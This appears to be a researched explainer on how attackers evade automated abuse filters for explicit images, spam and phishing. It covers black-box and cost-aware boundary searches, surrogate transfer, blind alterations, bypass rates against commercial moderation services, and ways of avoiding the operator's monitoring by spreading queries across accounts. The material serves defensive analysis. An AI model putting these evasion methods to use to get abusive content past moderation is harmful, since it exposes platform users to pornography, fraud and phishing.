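# Evasion of server-side abuse filters: image hosting, spam, phishing and not-safe-for-work detection

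## How abuse filters work and why they are attacked

Image hosts, social networks and email providers receive far more material than people could check, and some of it is pornography, fraud, spam or imagery of child abuse. Abuse filters do most of the checking. A filter is any automated system that allows, holds or blocks what users submit. It usually contains one or more classifiers, trained models that assign an input to a class such as "spam" or "explicit". It may also use handwritten rules and lists of material already known to be abusive.

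Operators mostly run these filters on their own servers, so an outsider cannot read the code or the weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour), but can submit something and watch what happens. Researchers call an attempt to evade a model under these conditions a black-box attack, and each submission whose outcome the attacker can observe is a query. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces a service offers for normal use. The problem is older than modern neural networks, and NIST's history includes work from 2004 on fooling the simple linear classifiers in spam filters.

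### Four kinds of filter

When someone uploads a photograph to a social network, the platform can run it through an explicit-image classifier before anyone else sees it. The classifier's output depends on the product. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial services that a platform can use instead of building its own. OpenAI's omni-moderation returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a label and a confidence score for each category of harm. Amazon Rekognition returns labels such as "Explicit Nudity" with confidence scores. Google Cloud SafeSearch rates each of five categories on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Amazon's and Google's outputs still have to be turned into a decision, so Alecci and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any label at all, or if Google rated a relevant category "likely" or higher. A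 platform could choose different thresholds. The platform posts the picture if it passes. If the classifier flags it, the platform blocks it and may throttle or suspend the account, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*.

Hash matching checks only whether a picture is a copy of one already identified as abusive. Microsoft (2009) announced PhotoDNA to do this, and *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* ranks it among the most widely used methods for finding known child sexual abuse material. When a photograph arrives, the software converts it to greyscale, lays a grid over it and gives each small square a numerical value. Together the values form the hash, a compact fingerprint of the image. The service compares that fingerprint with a set compiled by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the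 US clearinghouse for such material. Microsoft, its developer, says PhotoDNA still recognises known pictures after someone has altered them. Matching cannot find a newly made picture, because the set has no entry for it. Microsoft uses PhotoDNA as one of several layers of detection on photos and videos shared through its consumer services, alongside MD5, a standard file fingerprint that recognises only exact copies (*How we use Technology to detect harmful content*).

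Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP* describes an email filter that gives each incoming message a spam score, maps the score to a "spam confidence level", writes that level into the message's header (technical lines that mail programs normally hide) and acts on it. The levels run from 0 to 9, with -1 for mail that skipped filtering, and Microsoft generally considers a message bad at 5 or above. *What is the spam confidence level (SCL) in Microsoft 365?*, a vendor's guide by Chenard reviewed in September 2026, adds that in cloud organisations the level no longer decides the verdict or the action, so the header now gives a reader only partial information. The score depends on many signals. When a customer asked on Microsoft's forum how the scoring worked (Maxim (2025)), an employee replied that it was probabilistic and that even minor differences in content or routing could change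 the result.

Gmail's filter has several components, so one may still catch a message that gets past another. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, the company added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam, which by its own count blocked 20% more spam than before. Google, as quoted by 9to5Google (2024), then added another model that works like a supervisor, weighing hundreds of further signals when the existing defences flag a risky message.

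A phishing page impersonates a trusted party, typically a bank, to get a visitor's password or money. Nobody submits such a page for approval, so the filter has to go and find it. A detailed account of how comes from Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, in *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*, who described the system that Google was running in 2009. Take a fake bank login page. Its address reaches Google inside a spam email that Gmail has collected (about five million addresses a day at the time) or in one of roughly a thousand daily user reports. The system drops malformed addresses and any on a hand-made list of 2,778 safe, high-traffic sites. It examines the address itself, where a bank's name buried in a long host name is a bad sign. It looks up where the page is hosted, loads the page in an automated browser and extracts features of the content, such as a password field or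 images linked from the real bank's site. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, adds up the weighted evidence into a total *L* and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^*L* / (1 + e^*L*)

If the evidence balances, *L* is 0 and the score is 0.5. If the score is above 0.5, the system marks the page as phishing and adds it to the blocklist that browsers check, but a person reviews popular pages first.

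### Scores, thresholds and errors

The classifier in that system produces a score, and the cut-off of 0.5, called a threshold, turns the score into a decision. A false positive is harmless material that the filter flags, such as a picture of a cute puppy, an example from Debenedetti and colleagues. A false negative is abusive material that the filter accepts. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent people.

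That trade gets worse as abuse gets rarer. Only about 1.1% of the pages in the Google data were phishing, even though nearly all the pages came from spam. A classifier that checks 100,000 such pages, 1,000 of them phishing, might catch 900 of the phishing pages. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent pages, that adds 99 false flags, and about nine in ten of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 3%, the rate of an earlier research system that Whittaker and colleagues cite, that adds 2,970 false flags, and about three in four of its flags are wrong. An operator therefore cannot just keep lowering the threshold when attackers slip under it.

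A filter with a low false-negative rate can also miss many messages when volume is high. Google claims in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If both figures describe the same mail, up to about 10,000 bad messages a minute could still arrive.

An attacker who can see a filter's score learns from every attempt whether a change helped, even when the item stays blocked. With decision-only access, the attacker sees just "allowed" or "blocked". NIST uses this distinction to divide black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, consider decision-only access the most realistic case and offer spam filtering as an example. Microsoft's mail is a partial exception. Spam Resource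 (2024), a site about email delivery, found a spam level of 1 and a phishing level of 2 in the source of a bulk message sent to an ordinary Hotmail account. Commercial image services give the scores to their customers, but a platform that buys such a service need not pass them on to its users.

### Evasion and the bypass rate

An adversarial example is an input that resembles an original but gets a different output from the model. In much of the research on images, the change is too small for a person to notice. People who evade abuse filters can often make more noticeable changes, because the altered item only has to serve its purpose. An explicit picture has to stay recognisable. A phishing page, as Whittaker and colleagues observe, still has to look like the bank's site and ask the victim to do something, and a classifier can look for both.

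Real-world attackers seem to use simple methods. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. Because the sample included only uncertain cases, the study cannot show how often attackers fooled the detector outright.

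To compare filters, one needs a number. The bypass rate is the share of inputs flagged in their original form that the filter accepts after somebody has altered them:

bypass rate = (inputs flagged before alteration and accepted after it) ÷ (inputs flagged before alteration)

Alecci and colleagues call this measure the "attack success rate". In one of their tests, OpenAI's service flagged 912 of 1,000 unmodified pornographic images. When those 912 were converted to greyscale, the service accepted 4.17% of them, or 38 images.

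The bypass rate counts only images that the filter flagged before they were altered. On another collection the same service flagged only 704 of 3,010 images, so the bypass rate there leaves out the other 2,306, whether or not the service was right to pass them. A filter that misses a lot of unaltered abuse can therefore still have a low bypass rate, and an operator should look at the false-negative rate as well. Enough noise can also get a picture accepted while leaving little to see, so Alecci and colleagues report their results for adjustable alterations, such as noise and blur, at several fixed levels of similarity to the original.

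Evasion changes the input and leaves the model as it is. Poisoning corrupts the training data, and so the model itself. False reports misuse a service's complaint channel to target innocent people or sites. Whittaker and colleagues mention this risk in passing, warning that an unchecked list of user submissions would contain errors from "malicious abuse" as well as honest confusion. Attacks on chatbots try to make a generative model produce something that its developer meant to prevent, and NIST classifies them separately from evasion.

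### Why these filters attract attackers

Attackers benefit directly from getting past an abuse filter. An explicit picture that gets through reaches the platform's existing audience. A phishing page that gets through collects passwords, and Whittaker and colleagues quote an estimate by the research firm Gartner that phishers stole $1.7 billion in 2008. Whittaker and colleagues expected victims to report successful pages eventually, and concluded that a phisher could gain only time by defeating the classifier. That may be enough for the phisher. Phishing pages at the time stayed up for about three days on average, and most for less than a day, so a delay of a few hours before a page reached the blocklist covered much of its working life.

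These services also exist to accept submissions from strangers, so attackers can send queries without breaking in or stealing credentials. Debenedetti and colleagues note that a Facebook user can upload 1,000 images at once in an album. Attackers risk penalties when a query is flagged, but they can send harmless-looking ones with almost no risk or expense.

Attackers can also often see the result immediately. A post either appears or doesn't, and a message lands in the inbox or junk folder of an account the sender may well own. Phishing pages take longer to classify, but Google published its blocklist to browsers and gave other programs access through a public interface, so a page's creator could check whether it was listed.

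Attackers can also query commercial classifiers, which a platform may overlook. OpenAI offers omni-moderation free within its usage limits, and Alecci and colleagues made about 600,000 queries across the three services they studied. If a small image host relies on one of these services alone, an attacker can test images against the same classifier elsewhere without risking an account on the host.

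### Keeping the model on the server

Keeping the model on the server helps the operator in three ways. First, the attacker has no weights or code to inspect, and so cannot calculate directly which change would lower the score. Second, the operator sees every query. Chen and colleagues use this to detect attacks in progress by comparing new queries with earlier ones. They note that this defence would be impossible if the attacker had a copy of the model and could experiment in private. Third, the operator can change the model without asking anybody to install anything. Google retrained its phishing classifier every day, on about ten million samples from the previous three months.

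A filter's answers help an attacker even when its weights are secret. If the filter blocks one version of a picture and accepts a slightly different one, the attacker knows that the boundary between "explicit" and "allowed" lies between the two and can search there. NIST's survey of the research concludes that neural networks remain vulnerable even when the attacker sees only labels. An attacker can also keep most of the work out of the filter's logs by preparing an input on a surrogate model, a stand-in under the attacker's control, and submitting only the finished result. This sometimes works because of transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. Chen and colleagues say that their monitoring cannot detect such attacks.

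The alternative is to ship the filter to users' browsers or devices, as Google did with Chrome. Alongside the blocklist, Chrome carried a small classifier to catch phishing pages too new to be listed. In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered this classifier in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*. Google had obscured the features that the model looked for, but the researchers fully recovered 84.8% of its 2,130 scoring rules. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the classifier. Chrome requested a server check only for pages that its own classifier had scored as suspicious, so a page that evaded the classifier avoided that check as well.

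Google later gave Chrome a newer detector that judges a page by its appearance. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that they could bypass its image classifier completely with pages that still looked convincing to people. The 2016 and 2023 results apply to particular versions of one browser, and Google may have changed the detector since. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) studied browser-side protection over a longer period in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* and found low coverage, slow responses and many false negatives, which suggests that the weaknesses also appeared outside laboratory attacks.

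Still, a filter in the browser has the advantage of examining the page that the victim receives, which a server cannot easily do. Whittaker and colleagues conceded that a phisher could show Google's crawler a harmless page and show victims the fraudulent one.

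## What an attack requires and what it costs

When the model stays on the operator's server, an attacker can still get an item accepted in three ways. The first is to submit version after version, using the filter's decisions to guide the changes. The second is to develop the item on a surrogate model and submit only the finished version. The third is to crop the picture, blur it or remove its colour before submitting it, which requires no knowledge of the filter. These methods leave different traces in the operator's logs and place different demands on the attacker.

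### Searching for the boundary

An attacker with decision-only access can start from an explicit picture that the filter blocks and a badly degraded copy that it accepts. The decision boundary, the border between accepted and flagged pictures, lies between the two. The attacker can test versions in between, looking for an accepted one that is as close as possible to the original.

The first attack of this kind, published by Brendel and colleagues in 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. Debenedetti and colleagues report that later attacks need 10 to 1,000 times fewer, or roughly 100 to 10,000 queries. In their measurements on a standard image classifier, an attack called RayS needed the fewest queries, 328 for a typical picture. The count also depends on how close the altered image must be to the original. The 2017 attack took only 4,555 queries to reach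 the distance that Debenedetti and colleagues set as a target.

Such a search appears in the logs as hundreds or thousands of submissions that resemble each other far more than one person's photographs normally do, with the verdict flipping between "allowed" and "blocked". If the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, no single account looks very odd, and the operator has to compare submissions across accounts to see the pattern. Attackers who can see scores leave a more obvious trace. As Debenedetti and colleagues point out, score-based attacks typically start from the blocked original and modify it, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds.

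### Preparing the item on a surrogate

Debenedetti and colleagues call attacks prepared on a surrogate "perfectly stealthy" because the attacker makes no flagged queries before the attempt. But the attacker fits the alteration to the surrogate, whose decision boundary differs from the target's. Many of the altered items therefore fail, and each failure is a flagged query.

A successful transfer attack appears in the logs as a single accepted upload, with no earlier attempts to distinguish it from an ordinary photo. The operator will probably learn of it only if a user reports the image or a later check catches it.

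A surrogate that imitates the target closely should produce better results, and an attacker can build one by training it on the target's outputs. This requires querying the target, including with pictures that it flags, which an attacker wants to avoid, because the surrogate has to learn from both flagged and accepted pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues left open how many flagged examples this takes. The target's operator would see a large and varied collection of pictures, instead of the hundreds of copies of one picture that a boundary search produces.

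Attackers can also combine the methods by starting the search on the real filter from the surrogate's result. The operator then sees fewer near-duplicates.

### Altering the item blindly

An attacker can evade a filter without mathematics by cropping, masking or blurring images, as in the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found. This takes no model, no programming and perhaps a single query. If the filter blocks the altered picture, the attacker tries a different alteration or a different picture.

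Evasion attempts leave faint traces. An operator might see a blocked upload followed soon afterwards by a cropped or recoloured copy, or a run of unrelated pictures all altered in the same odd way. Innocent users do similar things. Someone whose beach photo the filter wrongly blocked, for example, may well crop it and try again. Audits of commercial image services in 2026 measured how often blind alterations succeed.

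### The price of a query

For years researchers ranked black-box attacks by the total number of queries they needed. Debenedetti and colleagues objected that this gives a blocked pornographic upload the same price as an accepted selfie, although only the first can cost the attacker an account. They proposed to count the cost of an attack like this:

cost = *Q*_total × *c*_0 + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged

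*Q*_total is the total number of queries the attacker makes, and *c*_0 is the base cost of each query. *Q*_flagged is the number of queries the filter flags, and *c*_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query. *Q*_total includes the flagged queries, so each of them costs *c*_0 + *c*_flagged.

The base cost, which is tiny on most platforms, covers processing, bandwidth, storage and the delay if the platform slows down heavy users. The extra cost comes from penalties such as a suspended account or a blocked network address. Attackers can get round these by buying more accounts, in which case *c*_flagged is roughly the price of an account divided by the number of violations it survives. At a hypothetical price of $2 for an account that survives seven violations, each flagged query would cost about 29 cents.

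A query counts as flagged if the classifier labels it abusive, so the count includes false positives but not successful evasions. Because the two costs vary widely between services, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts and letting readers apply their own prices. They also suggest that defenders measure how many flagged queries an attacker has to make before an attack works.

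The existing attacks did badly by that measure. The researchers ran them against a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and treated each picture's true class as the forbidden one. They measured the distance between an altered picture and the original in two ways. When the distance combined the changes across the whole image, the classifier flagged between 51% and 84% of the queries, depending on which of four attacks they used. When the distance was the largest change to any single colour value, it flagged 50% of the queries from the HopSkipJump attack and 74% from RayS.

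The share of flagged queries is so high because an attacker learns most from queries with uncertain outcomes, and near the boundary the filter has roughly even odds of flagging each one. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that if a platform suspends an account after ten violations, an attacker who triggers a flag with every second post loses the account after about 20 posts. Even the shortest search in the ImageNet test needed more than ten times as many queries.

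An attacker can lower the number and share of flagged queries by searching mostly on the accepted side of the boundary, but this takes more queries overall. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. Starting low and climbing cautiously breaks fewer eggs but takes many more drops.

They modified several existing attacks on this principle and reduced the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The modified attacks made more queries in total, and the increase depended on how distance was measured. When it was measured by the largest single change, the modified version of RayS made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries as the original. When it was measured over the whole image, the modified attacks made 350 to 1,420 times as many as the originals.

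### A test on a commercial detector

Debenedetti and colleagues ran most of these experiments on models they hosted themselves. They also attacked a commercial detector of explicit images, which rates each picture from 1 ("highly unlikely" to contain adult content) to 5 ("highly likely"), and counted a query as flagged if the rating was 4 or 5. Earlier attempts on commercial services had used only three to five pictures, because every query costs money. They could afford to use 200 because they tested only RayS and its cost-aware version, the one method they had found to work reliably with fewer than 500 queries.

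Standard RayS needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The cost-aware version needed 311, of which the detector flagged 79. The flagged share fell from 76% to 25%, at the price of 38% more queries. (The paper puts the increase at 21% in one place, which does not fit its own totals.)

These figures are for one typical picture. They mark the point at which half of the 200 pictures had an accepted version within the chosen limit, which allowed each colour value to change by at most 32 steps on a 255-step scale. An attacker with a harder picture would need more queries or would have to accept a larger change.

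With these numbers, the standard attack costs 225*c*_0 + 172*c*_flagged and the cost-aware attack costs 311*c*_0 + 79*c*_flagged. The cost-aware attack therefore costs less when *c*_flagged exceeds about 0.92 times *c*_0. Any platform that penalises violations at all will be well above that ratio, so an operator should assume that a competent attacker uses the cost-aware attack.

To turn flagged queries into accounts, Debenedetti and colleagues took Facebook's rules as they stood in 2023, when seven violations brought a restriction on posting. If an attacker abandons each account at that point, the standard attack uses up 172 ÷ 7, or 25 accounts after rounding up, and the cost-aware attack 79 ÷ 7, or 12. The same division shows what happens under stricter or more lenient rules:

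| Violations before the attacker abandons an account | Accounts, standard attack | Accounts, cost-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 79 |
| 3 | 58 | 27 |
| 5 | 35 | 16 |
| 7 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 18 | 8 |

If a platform acts after three violations instead of seven, either attack needs more than twice as many accounts. The cost-aware attack still needs fewer than half as many as the standard one, because the stricter rule multiplies both numbers by about the same factor. At three violations the cost-aware attack needs 27 accounts, about as many as the standard attack needs at seven (25). The stricter rule therefore roughly offsets the attacker's better technique, but it also applies to people whose harmless pictures the filter has wrongly flagged.

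Twelve accounts are probably a lot for someone who wants to post one explicit photo for fun. They may be worth using for an advertiser who can post the accepted version many times, unless the platform also recognises repeated copies.

### How far the example holds

To avoid collecting explicit material, Debenedetti and colleagues used non-pornographic ImageNet photographs that another classifier had confidently labelled as explicit. Photographs from a general collection are probably milder than much of what a platform blocks. If they are also closer to the detector's boundary, getting real pornography past the detector would take more queries or larger changes, but the experiment didn't test this.

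A change of 32 steps is about an eighth of the full range of a colour value, and the researchers describe the results as noticeable. The pictures were still explicit, though, which is all that most people evading such a filter need.

Ordinary image files also made the attack harder. They store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255 (8 bits), while laboratory attacks often rely on differences much smaller than one step. Those differences never reach a real service, so the attacker gets coarser answers. On models they ran themselves, the researchers got typical pictures accepted with a change of 8 steps, using 103 to 181 flagged queries. They suggest that the whole-number restriction is why the commercial detector required changes four times as large. Published query counts from attacks that ignore this restriction therefore overstate the danger to a real filter.

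The experiment's biggest limitation is that the detector imposed no penalties, since a service that sells the classification of explicit images expects its customers to send them. The researchers counted flags on this service and judged their consequences by the rules of another. A live platform might have reacted earlier, for instance to 311 nearly identical uploads. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier decision-only attacks on real systems had also targeted services with an open query interface and no apparent monitoring for abusive content. The test is good evidence of how many answers an attacker needs from a commercial classifier, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could collect them on a social network.

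### What a violation costs today

The figure of seven dates from 2023, when Meta announced higher penalty thresholds in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* after criticism that its enforcement was disproportionate. A strike is a violation that Meta records against an account. According to Silicon Republic, Meta said that heavier penalties from the seventh strike onwards gave well-meaning users enough guidance while still removing bad actors. An attacker who probes a filter with disposable accounts doesn't fit either group well.

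The same thresholds appear in Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024. For most violations on Facebook, the first strike results in a warning, and strikes two to six can result in blocks on particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike stops the user from creating content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven days, and the tenth and later strikes for 30 days each.

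An attacker can therefore keep using an account after seven violations. Somebody willing to wait out the first three restrictions, 11 days in all, could commit ten violations per account and need 8 accounts instead of 12. The estimate of 12 applies to an attacker who is unwilling to wait.

Other parts of the rules could raise or lower the estimate. Under Meta's *Counting strikes* (updated in April 2025), not every removal leads to a strike, strikes expire after a year, and several removals at once may count as a single strike if the user was not notified of each one. Under the last rule, a batch of probes could earn the attacker far fewer strikes than the number of flagged pictures suggests. An operator who copies the rule should at least keep the full count for its own monitoring.

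However, Meta's *Disabling accounts* (updated in July 2025) allows the company to remove an account after five strikes, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are. This seems inconsistent with a penalty scale that imposes its first one-day restriction at seven strikes. Five violations per account would mean 35 and 16 accounts. Meta also disables accounts created to get around its restrictions, as the attacker's are in the example. A single post of the worst material, such as child sexual exploitation, can be enough for Meta to disable an account.

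Instagram follows a different scheme, described most clearly in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta doesn't suspend Instagram accounts temporarily, but disables them when they reach a set number of ordinary strikes or a separate number of severe ones. The account in this case had been restricted ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and still hadn't reached the threshold for automatic removal. The restrictions only kept it from broadcasting live. An Instagram account may therefore stay active after far more than seven flagged uploads.

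Meta finally disabled that account because of threats against a journalist, along with other accounts linked to the same user. The calculation of 12 or 25 accounts is based on the assumption that losing one does not affect the others. If the platform can link the accounts, the attacker may lose them all at once and has to spend more to keep them from being linked.

According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account that had posted nothing except its profile picture, which showed leaders of a Romanian fascist movement. The account's name contained a racial slur. Two users had reported the account, and a human reviewer made the decision about the picture. Across this and the earlier cases, the number of violations an account can commit before it is disabled ranges from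 one to well over seven, depending on the service, the kind of material and whether a person looks at the account as a whole.

Platforms can also impose penalties milder than suspension. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, makes flagged accounts pass a test designed to prove that the user is a real person. The test takes an honest user a minute or so, but it could be a substantial burden for someone using software to run dozens of accounts.

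### When unflagged queries cost something too

In their main comparisons, Debenedetti and colleagues simplified the equation by setting *c*_0 to zero, which favours attacks that avoid flags no matter how many unflagged queries they make. Salmani and colleagues object that this number can be enormous. They estimate that a cost-aware version of HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts. At their assumed limit of 2,400 posts a day per account, the million unflagged queries take about 400 account-days.

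The estimate of 400 new accounts is a little high, because an account that reaches its daily limit works again the next day. An attacker could instead use 40 accounts for ten days. The estimate of 100 flagged queries also looks low. The ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues published imply about 600 flagged queries for some 1.1 million unflagged ones, and therefore about 60 accounts. Even so, the unflagged queries, which are supposedly free, still make up a large part of the cost.

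The objection has become stronger now that X limits accounts without paid verification to 50 original posts and 200 replies a day. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* reports that the company made the change quietly, and that the help page still mentioned the old limit of 2,400 as well. At 50 posts a day, a million queries take 20,000 account-days. If the attacker can also use replies for testing, the total falls to 4,000.

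A limit like this stops some attacks but barely affects others. The version of HopSkipJump designed to avoid flags makes about 340 fewer flagged queries than the ordinary version but over a million more unflagged ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query hurts the attacker at least 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the real ratio at 1,000 to 10,000, assuming that one account could make thousands of harmless posts within a few days but only five to ten violations. An unpaid account on X can now make only 150 original posts in three days, which lowers the ratio to between 15 and 30, too low for the flag-avoiding version to be worthwhile.

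The cost-aware version of RayS, by contrast, uses 311 queries. Spread over 12 accounts, that is about 26 each, which fits within a single day's allowance. A daily limit would have to be very low to hinder the attack, and would then annoy many ordinary users.

Salmani and colleagues also built attacks for any ratio between the cost of a flagged query and that of an ordinary one. Their search becomes more cautious as the cost of a flag rises, and works like an ordinary search when all queries cost the same. They report improvements of up to 40% in some settings, counting both lower total cost and smaller alterations, but the gain depends heavily on the ratio. In a test on one model, their changes to HopSkipJump cut the remaining distance from the original by about half for the same total cost when a flag cost 100 times as much as an ordinary query. The gain was about 5% when a flag cost only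 twice as much.

Salmani and colleagues' attacks also beat the earlier version of HopSkipJump designed to reduce flagged queries, even when they counted only flagged queries. Operators therefore shouldn't treat the 2023 query counts as the minimum an attack needs. But Salmani and colleagues tested their methods on 500 ImageNet pictures and on research models, including the image-and-text model CLIP. They did not test them on a commercial detector, so their results don't show how far the figure of 79 flagged queries would fall.

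### Pricing the simpler routes

The same equation can price a blind alteration, although its creators had searches in mind. Suppose an attacker applies one treatment to many different explicit pictures and doesn't care which of them gets through. If the bypass rate is *p*, the attacker submits on average 1/*p* pictures for each one accepted, and the filter flags all but one of them:

flagged queries per accepted picture = 1/*p* − 1

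Alecci and colleagues measured a 4.17% bypass rate for greyscale copies on OpenAI's service, or 24 submissions and 23 flags for each accepted picture. At seven violations per account, that takes three or four accounts, compared with 12 for the cost-aware search on the commercial detector. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different services and different pictures. The formula also leaves out an advantage of the search, which can produce an accepted version of one particular picture.

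Still, a blind alteration beats the 79 flagged queries of the cost-aware search as soon as its bypass rate exceeds 1.25%. If a filter blocked 98% of altered pictures, an attacker with a large stock of interchangeable pictures would get one through with fewer flagged queries, on average, than the best search that Debenedetti and colleagues ran against the commercial detector, and would need no skill to do it. An operator might read the same 98% as a sign that the filter was holding up well.

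The formula applies to transfer attacks too if *p* is the share of prepared items that fool the target. The attacker must also find or train a surrogate, but only once and where the operator cannot see it.

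## Evidence on explicit-image and other image classifiers

The evidence closest to real abuse comes from what spammers have managed to post, but there is little of it. Researchers have many more results from commercial moderation services, which show what a classifier accepts but not whether a platform would have allowed the post. They also have results from models run on their own computers, where they could use attacks that need the model's weights.

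### What spammers posted

In 2018, spammers on two large Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo, were advertising sex apps, gambling sites and similar products with explicit pictures that carried a web address, a messaging ID or a QR code. Both platforms banned explicit content, so the spammers altered the pictures to avoid detection. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected 4,042,698 images from popular posts, about 3.8 million from Tieba and 229,000 from Weibo comments. Their crawler checked the newest Tieba posts continuously to catch pictures before anyone deleted them.

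To find the altered advertisements, the researchers wrote software that kept only pictures with text or a QR code, cropped each person into a separate image and checked each crop for explicit content. A spammer has to leave some part of the picture appealing, and a classifier given only that part has less distortion to deal with. They then ran the remaining pictures through four existing detectors: commercial services from Google, Baidu and Clarifai, and a model that Yahoo had released publicly. They counted a picture only if at least one of the four had missed it.

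The paper reports 4,353 such pictures, about one in 930. Yahoo's model caught 39.7% of them, Baidu's service 35.5%, Google's 30.1% and Clarifai's 28.5%. (The paper gives 30.9% for Google, which doesn't match its count of 1,310.) In total, 35.6% of the pictures evaded all four detectors.

These figures understate the detectors' performance because the researchers left out every picture that all four caught. They also aren't bypass rates, because the researchers didn't have the unaltered originals to test. An operator can learn more from comparing the detectors. The best single detector caught 39.7% of the pictures, while 64.4% set off at least one of the four, so the detectors did not all miss the same pictures. Blocking everything that any of them flags would also combine their false positives, which the researchers did not measure.

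Some of the 4,353 pictures may not have been explicit at all. In a trial on 500 hand-labelled pictures, the software found 212 of 250 altered advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other pictures, an error rate of 8.4%. At that rate, four million pictures would have produced some 340,000 false alarms. The real error rate must have been far lower, or people must have removed the mistakes afterwards (the paper's introduction calls the pictures "confirmed"). Any harmless pictures that remained would have passed all four detectors and inflated the 35.6%.

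The spammers made no effort to hide their alterations. They added noise to 48.9% of the pictures, covered parts of 34.8% with stickers or similar items, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%. They changed the colours of only 3.7%. They used three or more methods on nearly a fifth of the pictures.

Yuan and colleagues also searched the whole collection for pictures with almost invisible changes that had passed all four detectors, and found none. To check that their software could find such pictures, they made 200 of them with a standard mathematical attack on Yahoo's model, and the software flagged 196. Spammers in 2018 therefore probably weren't using such attacks, at least on these platforms. The cropped and blurred phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined support a similar conclusion.

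The spammers posted the pictures from 3,080 Tieba accounts and 472 Weibo accounts, some of which they had hijacked from ordinary users. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 89% of the Tieba accounts, but 85% of the Weibo accounts were still active. A total of 251 users posted one picture 4,171 times. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image.

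Less is known about how common this is elsewhere. In a small check of popular posts on Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found six altered advertisements among 80,000 images, or about one in 13,000. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives spammers more reason to disguise explicit pictures. If they are right, an image host that bans all explicit content should expect more altered pictures than one that allows some.

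The collection also omits pictures that the platforms' filters blocked at upload, because it contains only those that stayed online long enough for the crawler to find them. It shows that crude alterations worked on live platforms, but it cannot be used to calculate how often attempts succeeded.

### The same crude methods against commercial services

Tests on commercial services can supply that missing denominator, because the researchers know which pictures they submitted. In an early test, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, attacked the image-moderation services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. They reported that simple image processing had a success rate of almost 100% against all five. More elaborate attacks, which needed up to a few thousand queries, worked on between 12% and 91% of pornographic pictures, depending on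 the attack and the service.

The 100% figure is weak evidence because *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* used only 100 pictures in each of three categories and kept strengthening some of the alterations until the service accepted the picture. The results for unaltered pictures are more informative. The services recognised between 54 and 95 of the 100 pornographic pictures, and the three that checked for violence recognised between 30 and 67 of the 100 violent ones. All of these results are dated, since the companies have had seven years to change their models.

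In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues published a much larger test, with about 600,000 queries. To compare providers, they drew 1,000 pictures at random from a research collection of pornography. OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged 912 of the unaltered pictures, Amazon Rekognition flagged 962 and Google SafeSearch flagged 985.

The researchers then tried seven blind alterations. Three were changes of colour that work the same way on every picture. The other four, two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, had an adjustable strength. These are the bypass rates for the three colour changes:

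| Alteration | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour change A | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Colour change B | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Colour change C | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |

The lowest rate is about eight pictures out of 985, and the highest is 423 out of 962. At the highest rate, an attacker would trigger an average of 1.3 flags for each accepted picture, so an account that stays open through seven violations could post about five explicit pictures before the attacker has to abandon it.

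Most of the lower rates would also be high enough for an attacker. Seven of the nine are above 1.25%, and above that rate a blind alteration results in fewer flagged queries than the best search in the 2023 test on a commercial detector.

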